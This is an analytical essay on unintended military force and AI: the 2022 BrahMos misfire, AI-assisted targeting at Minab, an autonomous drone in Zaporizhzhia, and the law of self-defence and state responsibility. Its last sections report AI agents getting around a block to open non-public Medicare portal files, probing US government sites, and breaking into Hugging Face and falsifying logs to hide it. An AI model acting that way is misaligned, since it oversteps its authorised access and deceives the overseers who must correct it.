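On the evening of 9 March 2022, a missile flew from northern India and came down near Mian Channu, a town in Pakistan's Punjab province. It damaged some property but hurt nobody. Neither government named the type at first, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) concluded from its speed, range and wreckage that it was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's air force published the times its radar had recorded for the flight.

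| Pakistani time | What the radar showed |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | A fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying south-west at two and a half to three times the speed of sound |
| Some 70 to 80 km later | The object turns north-west, towards Pakistan |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes 124 km inside Pakistan |

Pakistani officers therefore watched the missile for 6 minutes and 46 seconds. It seemed harmless at first, flying at about 40,000 feet, apparently towards an Indian firing range, until it made what the officers called a "sudden maneuver", according to The War Zone's *India Admits It Accidentally Fired A Cruise Missile Into Pakistan*. Once it crossed the border, they had less than four minutes, about as long as Captain Rogers had on the *Vincennes*.

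Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Pakistani officials explained that peacetime measures differ from those used during war or escalation. Technical limits may also have played a part, since a BrahMos is very hard to intercept. Nobody in Pakistan had to work out India's intentions in those few minutes, because the peacetime rules, written earlier, allowed the air force to wait until after the impact.

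India could have explained at once through the hotlines that the two armed forces have for emergencies, but Pakistani officials said that India did not use them. At a press conference on 10 March, Pakistan's military described the missile as unknown and "certainly unarmed". India said nothing until 11 March, two days after the launch, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable".

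Meanwhile, according to press reports, Pakistan had suspended all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The alert lasted until the afternoon of 14 March, three days after India's admission. Pakistani commanders evidently would not rely on India's word alone. If Indian commanders had detected the alert without knowing about the stray missile, they could have mistaken it for preparations to attack.

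Once a formal inquiry had begun, India changed its explanation to human error, and officials spoke of possible lapses by a group captain and a few others. A purely technical fault was hard to believe, because Indian defence sources said that somebody would have had to bypass the missile's safety locks and enter launch codes. The Wire noted that the launch took place after sunset, when crews rarely do standard maintenance on missiles. Editorji reported that in August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers after finding that they had violated standard procedures. The Federation of American Scientists thinks human error plausible but points out that India also had a commercial reason to prefer that explanation. Six weeks before the launch, India had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for $375 million, and a technical fault would have made the missile harder to export.

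Some Pakistani analysts have never accepted the official account. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research centre after the Indian Air Force gave a court more details, rules out an accident and argues that the launch was either inadvertent or deliberate. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because Kazmi calls a careless act inadvertent and reserves "accident" for pure chance. Strategists would still call a careless launch accidental if nobody in authority ordered it. But Kazmi also leaves open the possibility that India launched the missile deliberately, and India's two days of silence and revised explanation encouraged such suspicions.

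### What marked it as an accident

Pakistan could treat India's launch as an accident because of several conditions. If any of them had been different, Pakistan might have responded differently to the same mistake.

| Condition in March 2022 | If it had been different | Would an automated air defence have taken it into account? |
|---|---|---|
| There was only one missile | Several missiles heading for different bases would have looked like an attack | Yes, because it tracks every incoming object, though it would still engage a lone one |
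| It carried no live warhead | Deaths would have brought pressure to retaliate even for a genuine mistake | No, because radar cannot detect whether a warhead is live |
| India was not preparing for war | In a crisis, the missile could have looked like the first shot | Only if people had given it that information, for example by choosing a peacetime setting |
| Pakistan could afford to wait | A missile heading for a nuclear command post might have forced a decision during the flight | No, because it is built to act during the flight |
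| India eventually admitted the launch | Silence or a denial would have left only suspicion | No, because the admission came two days later |

Calm between the two countries probably mattered most. During the February 2019 crisis, Indian aircraft bombed a target near the Pakistani town of Balakot, and Pakistan signaled to India by convening the body that directs its nuclear arsenal. A stray missile that week would have arrived when Pakistani officers were expecting more attacks.

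A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could change their judgement. Suppose an attacker would send a single missile only one time in ten, while an accident nearly always involves just one. Suppose also that a missile without a live warhead is ten times as likely in an accident as in an attack. If the two clues are independent, together they make an attack a hundred times less likely relative to an accident. In a calm month, officers might initially think an attack four times as likely as an accident, and the clues would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 4 per cent. In a crisis, they might initially think an attack a hundred times as likely, and the same clues would lower their estimate to 50 per cent.

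These clues cannot rule out every deliberate hostile act. India might have sent a single unarmed missile in peacetime to test Pakistan's radar. Pakistan could tolerate that possibility because a test, unlike the start of a war, did not require an immediate response.

The second clue, that the missile was unarmed, also came late. Pakistani officers could establish this only after it had landed, so they had to risk an explosion to find out. An automated system that only intercepted incoming missiles might have helped. It could have destroyed the BrahMos over Pakistan without harming anyone in India, and it would have saved lives if the warhead had been live. The main danger would have been to other aircraft, since flight-tracking data showed several airliners close to the missile's path.

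An automated system that also fired at the launch site would have acted before anyone examined the wreckage or heard from India, and it might have hit the wrong place. Pakistan's radar first picked up the missile near Sirsa, and Pakistani officers announced that it had come from there. Indian officials later said it had taken off near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. The Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely because Ambala has a known BrahMos base nearby and Sirsa does not. Return fire at Sirsa, which has an Indian air force base, could have struck people who had not launched anything.

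## AI targeting and autonomous drones in the wars of 2026

In June 2019, the loss of one American drone occupied the US president for most of a day. By early December 2026, Iran had shot down eight American drones in a month, according to unnamed US officials cited in The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 279*. The two countries had been at war since 28 February, so there was no question that Iran had meant to hit them.

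The United States and Israel chose to start that war, as Russia chose to invade Ukraine in 2022, so neither war as a whole could be an accident. But each consists of many thousands of strikes. Software helps prepare some of them, and in Ukraine it may have picked some of the targets. Someone can therefore be killed in a deliberately started war without anyone having decided on that particular death.

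### A thousand targets in a day

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the American campaign against Iran, has confirmed that his forces use "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process large amounts of data. According to Arab News, he said the tools did in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools. American forces have a system called Maven, built by the software company Palantir, which combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets.

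Cooper was describing how long it takes to process data, not how long an officer then spends on each target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds on average, but that rate does not prove that anybody was rushed. If 100 teams had shared the work, each would have had almost two and a half hours per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before.

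Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* gives further evidence that time ran short. It relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had reduced the time for finalising targets. The administration was choosing when to start the war and how hard to strike, though a massive first blow does have a military purpose, since an enemy who survives a weaker one can hide what is left. The planners of February 2026 were short of time largely because their own government wanted speed, whereas Captain Rogers on the *Vincennes* had minutes because an aircraft was approaching his ship.

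### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that after the first explosion the children gathered around their teachers, and then the second missile struck.

Counts of the dead differ. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Of those pupils, 73 were boys, though newspapers often call the school a girls' school. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among more than 150 dead, and Arab News gives a total of at least 168.

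The Pentagon began an investigation in March but has not published the result, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI had contributed. The school had once been part of a military compound, but a wall had separated the two for years. In 2019, an analyst reportedly noted changes at the site in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

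Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Moffett (2026) notes in *Faster, not wiser* that officials had earlier blamed outdated data rather than the technology. Both accounts can be true, because people can feed a system bad data and also trust it to find the errors.

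The United States has not officially confirmed that it used AI in this strike. DeCamp noted that, as of October, it had not admitted carrying out the strike, although some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that it had. The leaked findings are narrower than some headlines suggest. They describe people who relied on software to catch a mistake, but do not establish that software chose the school.

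The Pentagon's delays make this harder to settle. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related review. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to hold the main report until after the elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly complete for months. The report had still not appeared by early December.

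### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. One of them hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded beside people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that no operator had chosen the drone's final target. The evidence for this is uneven.

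| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attack on the petrol station killed three people | Ukrainian media reported the attack, with two dead and nine wounded, on the same day | Well documented |
| Drones of this type carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer sold from $249 | Reporters photographed the modules in two wrecks, and Nvidia recognised its product | Confirmed for those two drones |
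| Nobody was steering the drones | Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for reaching an operator, and said the group sent out no radio signals | A Ukrainian finding |
| The software could choose a target | Ukrainian specialists read code that showed what objects it had learned to attack | A Ukrainian finding |
| Software chose the target of the drone that killed three people | Ukrainian investigators say they examined its wreckage | The newspaper's article does not show that wreckage |

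The last point comes from Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which examines the evidence piece by piece. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas prove little alone, because a drone without a radio could follow a programmed route. The claim of autonomous targeting therefore depends mostly on the code. Several reports cite Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, as calling this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she says this is so if the findings are confirmed.

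According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drones to a particular petrol station, where the software looked for something it recognised, most likely propane tanks. That still fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but people made the larger choice of where to attack, and the software chose among the objects there.

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they arrive. A drone with no radio link has no signal to jam, and it does not reveal where its operator is. The Russians left the operator out for these reasons rather than for speed, since they had plenty of time to consider whether to attack the petrol station. But without an operator, they could not call the drone off when people ran for shelter.

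They probably knew what they were giving up, since the attack was not the first of its kind. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described such drones over the city three days earlier, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing them there since May. Ukraine's former defence minister says Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets, in Russian-held Crimea.

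### Approval in seconds

If Cooper's rule that humans make the final decision held at Minab, somebody approved the school as a target. Humans could follow that rule and still decide very quickly. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying and approving a strike. Arab News cites reports that software helped Israeli analysts increase the number of targets they produced in Gaza from roughly 50 a year to a peak of 100 a day. Israel's military disputes part of this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender, the best known of the systems, is a database for comparing intelligence sources and that the military has no AI system that identifies terrorists.

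The time people spend studying the evidence beforehand matters more than the time they take to approve a strike. A soldier who has watched a truck for an hour may need only a few seconds, because he only has to confirm that it is still the same truck. Someone who first sees the target on the approval screen needs longer.

More time would not always help. An officer who spent an hour on the old file about Minab would have read about a military compound without learning that the site had changed. The officer could have asked in seconds when the picture was taken, and satellite images had shown the changes for years. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had little but a label to judge by. Automation bias makes the problem of relying on poor information worse.

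Armies may also have less need to approve targets in seconds than it seems. One officer could spend five minutes on each of 100 targets in a shift of a little over eight hours. Armies that allow less time have decided how many people to assign to the work and how much checking to expect from them.

A commander could test whether an officer is really checking targets by adding a few known to be wrong to the list. An officer who rejects only those is probably deliberating, even if quickly, while one who approves everything is signing without checking.

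### Error, recklessness or policy

The Zaporizhzhia attack looks like an accident or a crime depending on whether one examines the drone's flight or the decision to launch it. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. But somebody chose to attack a petrol station in a city, where bystanders were likely, with a weapon that nobody could recall. If Russian units did this repeatedly, as Ukraine says, their commanders had accepted such deaths as a matter of policy. Moffett argues that civilians were not the target, but that treating all fuel containers as targets is probably a war crime anyway.

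Nothing published about Minab suggests that an American officer meant to hit a school. An officer might have attacked it by mistake because the record was outdated. But officials also mentioned a rushed schedule and cuts to civilian-protection staff, and the outdated record does not excuse these because people chose them. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to Moffett, the mission reasoned that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The United States denies the mission's claims.

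Iranian embassies have called for the commanders responsible to be punished. Iran did not accept an accident as an excuse in 1988 either, and the United States' silence gives it little reason to accept one now. Because the two countries were already at war, Minab cannot show whether Iran would have responded less harshly to an admitted mistake than to a deliberate attack.

Outsiders can examine a crater and bits of a missile, but these reveal little about what anyone intended. The following records would help.

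| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The dates of the images and the database entry behind a target | Whether planners should have known that their information was old |
| A log of what the software displayed | Whether it proposed the target, and whether anybody ignored a warning |
| The times at which an officer opened and approved each target, and how many the officer refused | Whether the approval involved any checking |
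| Orders about the number of targets and the staff for protecting civilians | Whether superiors had accepted a higher risk of mistakes |
| A drone's code and its list of target types | What its makers built it to attack |

Armed forces may not keep all of these records. According to Hehir, when pressed about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said nobody could determine whether AI had been used. If that is also true of Minab, even an honest inquiry could not answer the question fully.

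Evidence of whether an operator or software selected a drone's target may be inside the wreck. Both kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted it. If the Russians had encrypted it, the investigators would have been left with the missing antennas, which fit either explanation.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI-enabled systems offer "plausible deniability". She argued that people remain responsible for mistakes but may feel less responsible, and so become more willing to use force. She offered no measurements of this. Washington's refusal to admit the Minab strike can also be explained without it, since governments concealed their mistakes long before they had AI.

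### The claim of precision

Supporters of military AI say it makes strikes more precise. Cooper says it allows "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, developers argue that a self-targeting drone is more precise than a remote pilot in battle at recognising the objects it has learned.

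The most specific figure comes from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, which says its guidance module costs from $150 and makes drones two to five times as likely to hit. The firm has a commercial interest in this claim, but some improvement is plausible because the module stays locked on a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but that number would have grown as units used more such drones, even if each drone was no more accurate than before.

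All this evidence is about hitting a target once somebody has selected it. Both missiles at Minab hit the selected building. Figures on how often AI helps a staff select the right building are much harder to find.

AI can also make each strike more accurate and still lead to more mistakes, because it increases the number of strikes. Suppose that an air force without AI attacks 200 targets a day and one in 100 is a mistake, which makes two mistaken strikes a day. If it attacks 1,000 a day with AI and only one in 200 is a mistake, it makes five. These numbers are invented, but the United States and Israel did claim to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war, which Hehir says is more than the campaign against the Islamic State hit in its first six months.

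The war with Iran does not so far support the possible defense that a faster campaign ends sooner and so kills fewer people overall. In early December, more than nine months after the war began, the fighting over the Strait of Hormuz was reportedly at its most intense since the summer.

Hehir, who wants binding rules on such weapons, adds that the law requires commanders to weigh civilian harm strike by strike. They could judge each of 1,000 strikes in a day acceptable without anybody considering the total harm. People would then have deliberated about the war, and perhaps about each target, but nobody would have decided how much civilian harm was acceptable for the whole day's bombing.

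### Why institutions still matter

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that machines will take over war in the way the speed argument assumes, joking that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he argues that AI has succeeded in business because business supplies what it needs, including plentiful data, many chances to practise and laws that most people obey, whereas war is comparatively rare, confusing and lawless.

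Lindsay argues that armies that adopt AI need more people to maintain data, connect systems, repair faults and decide what the results mean. His reasoning comes from economics. Cheaper bread increases demand for butter and jam, and cheaper automation similarly increases demand for whatever makes it useful. He expects automation to work best in orderly settings with established procedures, and judgement about the aims and conduct of a war to stay with human institutions.

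His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with a largely automated system. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels in the 1980s. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions or know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. Programmers usually made military software reliable by correcting it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but they would have no time to do this in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

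Minab fits Lindsay's argument well, if the leaks are accurate. The military automated part of targeting but neglected the human work that the automated part depended on. It had software that could handle a thousand targets, but it had not connected the analyst's 2019 note to the database, and it had cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

The Zaporizhzhia case fits Lindsay's argument less well. Lindsay would expect a machine to manage a task as narrow as recognising a propane tank, but the drone missed. The Russians apparently set it this task in a crowded city with jammed signals and no institution around the drone to correct it. Poor performance may not be enough to keep such weapons out of use, because an army that fires cheap drones in waves can tolerate many misses if it does not care where they land.

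## Force and intrusions that nobody ordered: the law and the AI agent cases of 2026

The strikes on Minab and Zaporizhzhia took place in wars that governments had already chosen to fight. Between states at peace, a shot that nobody ordered raises different legal questions. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". After an unintended shot, lawyers have to ask whether the victim may fire back and whether the state that fired broke the law and owes reparations. The answers can differ, so a state may have to pay for the damage from a stray missile even if the victim had no right to fire back.

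### Whether an armed attack needs an intention

The International Court of Justice came closest to requiring intent in its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003. In October 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, in Kuwaiti waters. In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine. The United States blamed Iran both times, attacked Iranian oil platforms in response and called this self-defence. Iran sued the United States over the attacks on the platforms.

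The judges rejected the American claim, largely because the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible. They also considered what the attacker had aimed at. The missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, so they reasoned that nobody could have aimed it at that particular tanker, only programmed it to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. A mine had earlier damaged another tanker, the *Bridgeton*, and the judges found no proof that anyone had laid it "with the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels".

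If that were the test, many attacks by autonomous weapons would not count as attacks. A drone that flies to a stretch of sea and strikes whatever matches its target list is much like the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. The test would also reward carelessness, because a state that scattered mines across a shipping lane could say it had not targeted the particular ship that hit one. On a narrower reading, the judges were asking whether Iran had attacked the United States or somebody else, not about anyone's state of mind. They did accept that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence.

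Other international lawyers hold that an armed attack has no mental element and that only the scale and effects of the force count. In their view, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine decided to use force, or whether either was mistaken. When a software fault causes a battery to sink a ship, the sinking is an armed attack if it would have been one on a minister's orders.

Allowing self-defence whether or not anybody intended the attack has a practical advantage, though it sounds harsh. A crew with a missile coming towards it cannot know whether anybody meant to launch it. If the right to self-defence depended on intention, the crew could not know whether it was allowed to defend itself.

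Intention matters later, because force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. In the strait, destroying a launcher that is about to fire again may be necessary, whether the cause is a fault or an order. Once the northern minister has telephoned, explained the fault and switched the battery off, destroying it is no longer necessary. A government that wants to stay within the law therefore has a reason to find out what happened, if it has time.

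The best-known statement of this rule followed an attack in 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave "no moment for deliberation". Lawyers accepted long before computers that a state might lawfully use force without deliberating.

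### Answering for what nobody intended

Deciding what a state owes usually starts with a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. They do not generally require that anybody intended the breach.

International law attributes soldiers' conduct to their state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The missile that two Soviet generals fired over Cuba in 1962 was therefore legally an act of the Soviet Union, although a strategist would call it accidental escalation. The stray missile of 2022 was likewise an act of India. The rule easily covers an autonomous battery, because the armed forces chose it, set it up and switched it on.

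A state is responsible for what private people do only if it instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopts their conduct as its own. But it can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody.

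The law is unsettled on whether a mistake excuses a state that uses force. Under a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state may act in self-defence only if an armed attack has really occurred, so a state that fires at an imagined attacker breaks the law however careful it was. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Britain, France, Germany, Brazil and several other countries seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, the scholar who has studied the question most fully, would tentatively excuse an honest and reasonable mistake in on-the-spot defence, when the need is as urgent as Webster described.

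That excuse could help Captain Rogers, who had about four minutes. It is harder to apply to a machine if automation moves the decision earlier, to a time when nobody is rushed. Whoever set the southern frigate to return fire within two seconds may have had months to think about it.

The other possible excuse is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to keep an obligation. A storm that blows a military aircraft across a border is a typical example. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk. These limits would usually rule out the excuse for a fault in a weapon the state had built, tested and deployed.

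A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop and repair the damage, for instance by paying compensation or apologising. The injured state may put pressure on it by peaceful means. Whether it may also use force depends on how serious the act was. The International Court of Justice has reserved self-defence for the gravest uses of force, while the United States has long claimed the right to defend itself against any unlawful one. The American position makes it harder to treat a small accident as damage to be repaired rather than a reason to fight.

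### Three accidents under water

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, has worked out how these rules might apply to machines. In each of her three scenarios, State A has deployed armed underwater vehicles to defend it without further orders.

In the simplest scenario, two warships from State B pass peacefully through State A's territorial waters. The software in A's vehicles malfunctions, treats the ships as an imminent threat and sinks both. If the law allows no mistakes, A has committed a wrongful act. If it allows reasonable ones, the outcome depends on how A trained and tested the vehicles. Deeks would require A to prove that it had been careful, and would expect it to withdraw and retest the vehicles. Lawyers disagree about whether A would owe compensation if its mistake was excusable.

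In her next scenario, an enemy, State B, secretly corrupts the data from which A's vehicles learn. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a State C warship, and fire at both the ship and a naval centre on C's territory. A is probably responsible if reasonable security or testing would have revealed the tampering. If B got past reasonable defences after the tests, A could argue force majeure. B might be responsible for the attack on C if it could have foreseen that the vehicles would fire at others.

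C, meanwhile, has suffered what looks like a deliberate attack by A. Deeks argues that C should not respond with force if it believes A's explanation, but A would have to contact C immediately and might have to let it examine the vehicles' records. A may not be able to explain the attack that quickly, because finding corrupted training data could take weeks, and Deeks allows in her first scenario that developers might never learn why a system failed. An honest government in A could tell C only that it did not know what had happened.

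In the last scenario, nothing malfunctions. A's vehicles meet B's just outside A's territorial waters and approach to study them with sonar. B's vehicles are trained to jam such sonar. A's are trained to treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's are trained to fire at anything that shoots towards them, and they sink A's.

This is close to the exchange in the strait, and it tests the claim that such a clash is structured like an accident. Nobody chose the whole sequence of events, but Deeks concludes that both states probably acted unreasonably, because each should have foreseen that its machines would meet another country's. She suggests that they might have pleaded force majeure in 2015, but such encounters are now foreseeable. She also doubts that the jamming was threatening enough to justify warning shots. On her analysis, two governments can each be at fault for a fight that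 neither wanted nor decided to start.

The standard she applies is that a state must act in good faith and with objectively reasonable care. It should use enough good data, test the system under realistic conditions, review whether the weapon is lawful and make sure it uses only necessary and proportionate force. She would add extra checks before deployment:

- require very high confidence in the system's performance;
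- have friendly hackers try to break into it;
- run it against a rival system that the state itself or an ally has built.

If governments think reasonable care does not require all this, Deeks proposes that they adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution". She thinks that standard would very probably have prevented all three accidents.

She may be too hopeful about the third, because a state can test its vehicles only against its own guess at a rival's settings. A would also struggle to prove that it had been careful, because it would have to release test results that B could use to defeat A's vehicles.

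The law is also slow. The United States and Iran took nearly eight years to settle the case of Iran Air 655, but C's cabinet would have to decide what to do that night. Deeks's best argument for settling the standard in advance is that victims would then react more predictably to a machine's mistake. For that to happen, C must expect A to pay for an accident and to tell the truth about whether it was one.

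### The agent in the Medicare portal

In 2026 governments had to respond to intrusions that nobody had ordered. The intrusions came from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers and online with little supervision.

In June, as part of an internal test, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in Australia. When a government website blocked its access to some material, the agent got around the restrictions and opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The files included aggregate health figures and internal file names. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records.

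Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs who learned of the breach and when, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past tests and training | 54 |
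| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
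| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI said it spent the gap between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to report such incidents even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he accepted a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. Albanese had already said investigators would ask why the government's systems had not detected it.

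Nobody in Canberra used the language of war. The agency's staff first treated the email as a report of a software flaw to confirm and fix, and rated the incident "low impact". In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Albanese calls the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complains that the agent did not take no for an answer. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the access unauthorised and its effects "relatively minor". The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

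OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. Services Australia checked its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. Such logs can show which files were opened, but they provide little evidence of what the people behind the software intended. For that, Australia relied mostly on OpenAI's word.

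Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites that summer, and that the company paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing this. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. In the hypothetical strait, an admiral had to forge the records to disguise an attack as a fault. The agents at Hugging Face falsified records without being told to, so a false log is no longer good evidence that a person had something to hide.

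### Why nobody called it an attack by a state

Under the rules on attribution, an OpenAI test is not an act of the United States unless the US government instructed, directed or controlled it. Nothing in the published account suggests that it did. The government might still bear some responsibility if it had known of the intrusion and failed to warn anyone, as Albania did with the mines, but even OpenAI seems not to have known for most of the summer.

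The effects were also far too small to count as an armed attack, even if the agent had been acting for a government. Reading statistics and file names does nothing like the damage of a bomb. Spies regularly break into other countries' computers, and their targets normally protest, expel diplomats or do the same in return.

Australia and the United States are also allies, so Australians had no reason to suspect a military purpose when an American program looked for information on medical spending. In the cases involving US government sites, both the agents and the targets were American. These cases show that governments can accept an intrusion as unintended when the company admits it, the two countries trust each other and nobody is hurt, but they don't show what would happen without those conditions.

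Kwon pointed out to the inquiry that other people could deliberately use agents to do what OpenAI's had done by accident. An agent sent by a hostile intelligence service to map a health system might have opened the same files. Australia would have struggled to tell the two apart from the evidence in the portal alone.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He could not see how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The two countries had been discussing a communications link for such cases since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because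 the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls. Both governments returned to the idea of a link in spring 2026, alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. Neither statement defines an incident, and they differ mainly in that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

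Specialists who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold could fill the channel with trivial reports, while with a high one the two governments would first use it in a disaster, without practice.

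Before a November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving their models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent leads the AI talks with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the next round is on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

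The summit also produced a broader promise, at least by the American account. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on weapons. The article also raises the question of whether human approval of a whole operation would be enough. Even a strict version of the promise would apply only to major operations, so it would not cover the strait, where one battery fired at one drone.

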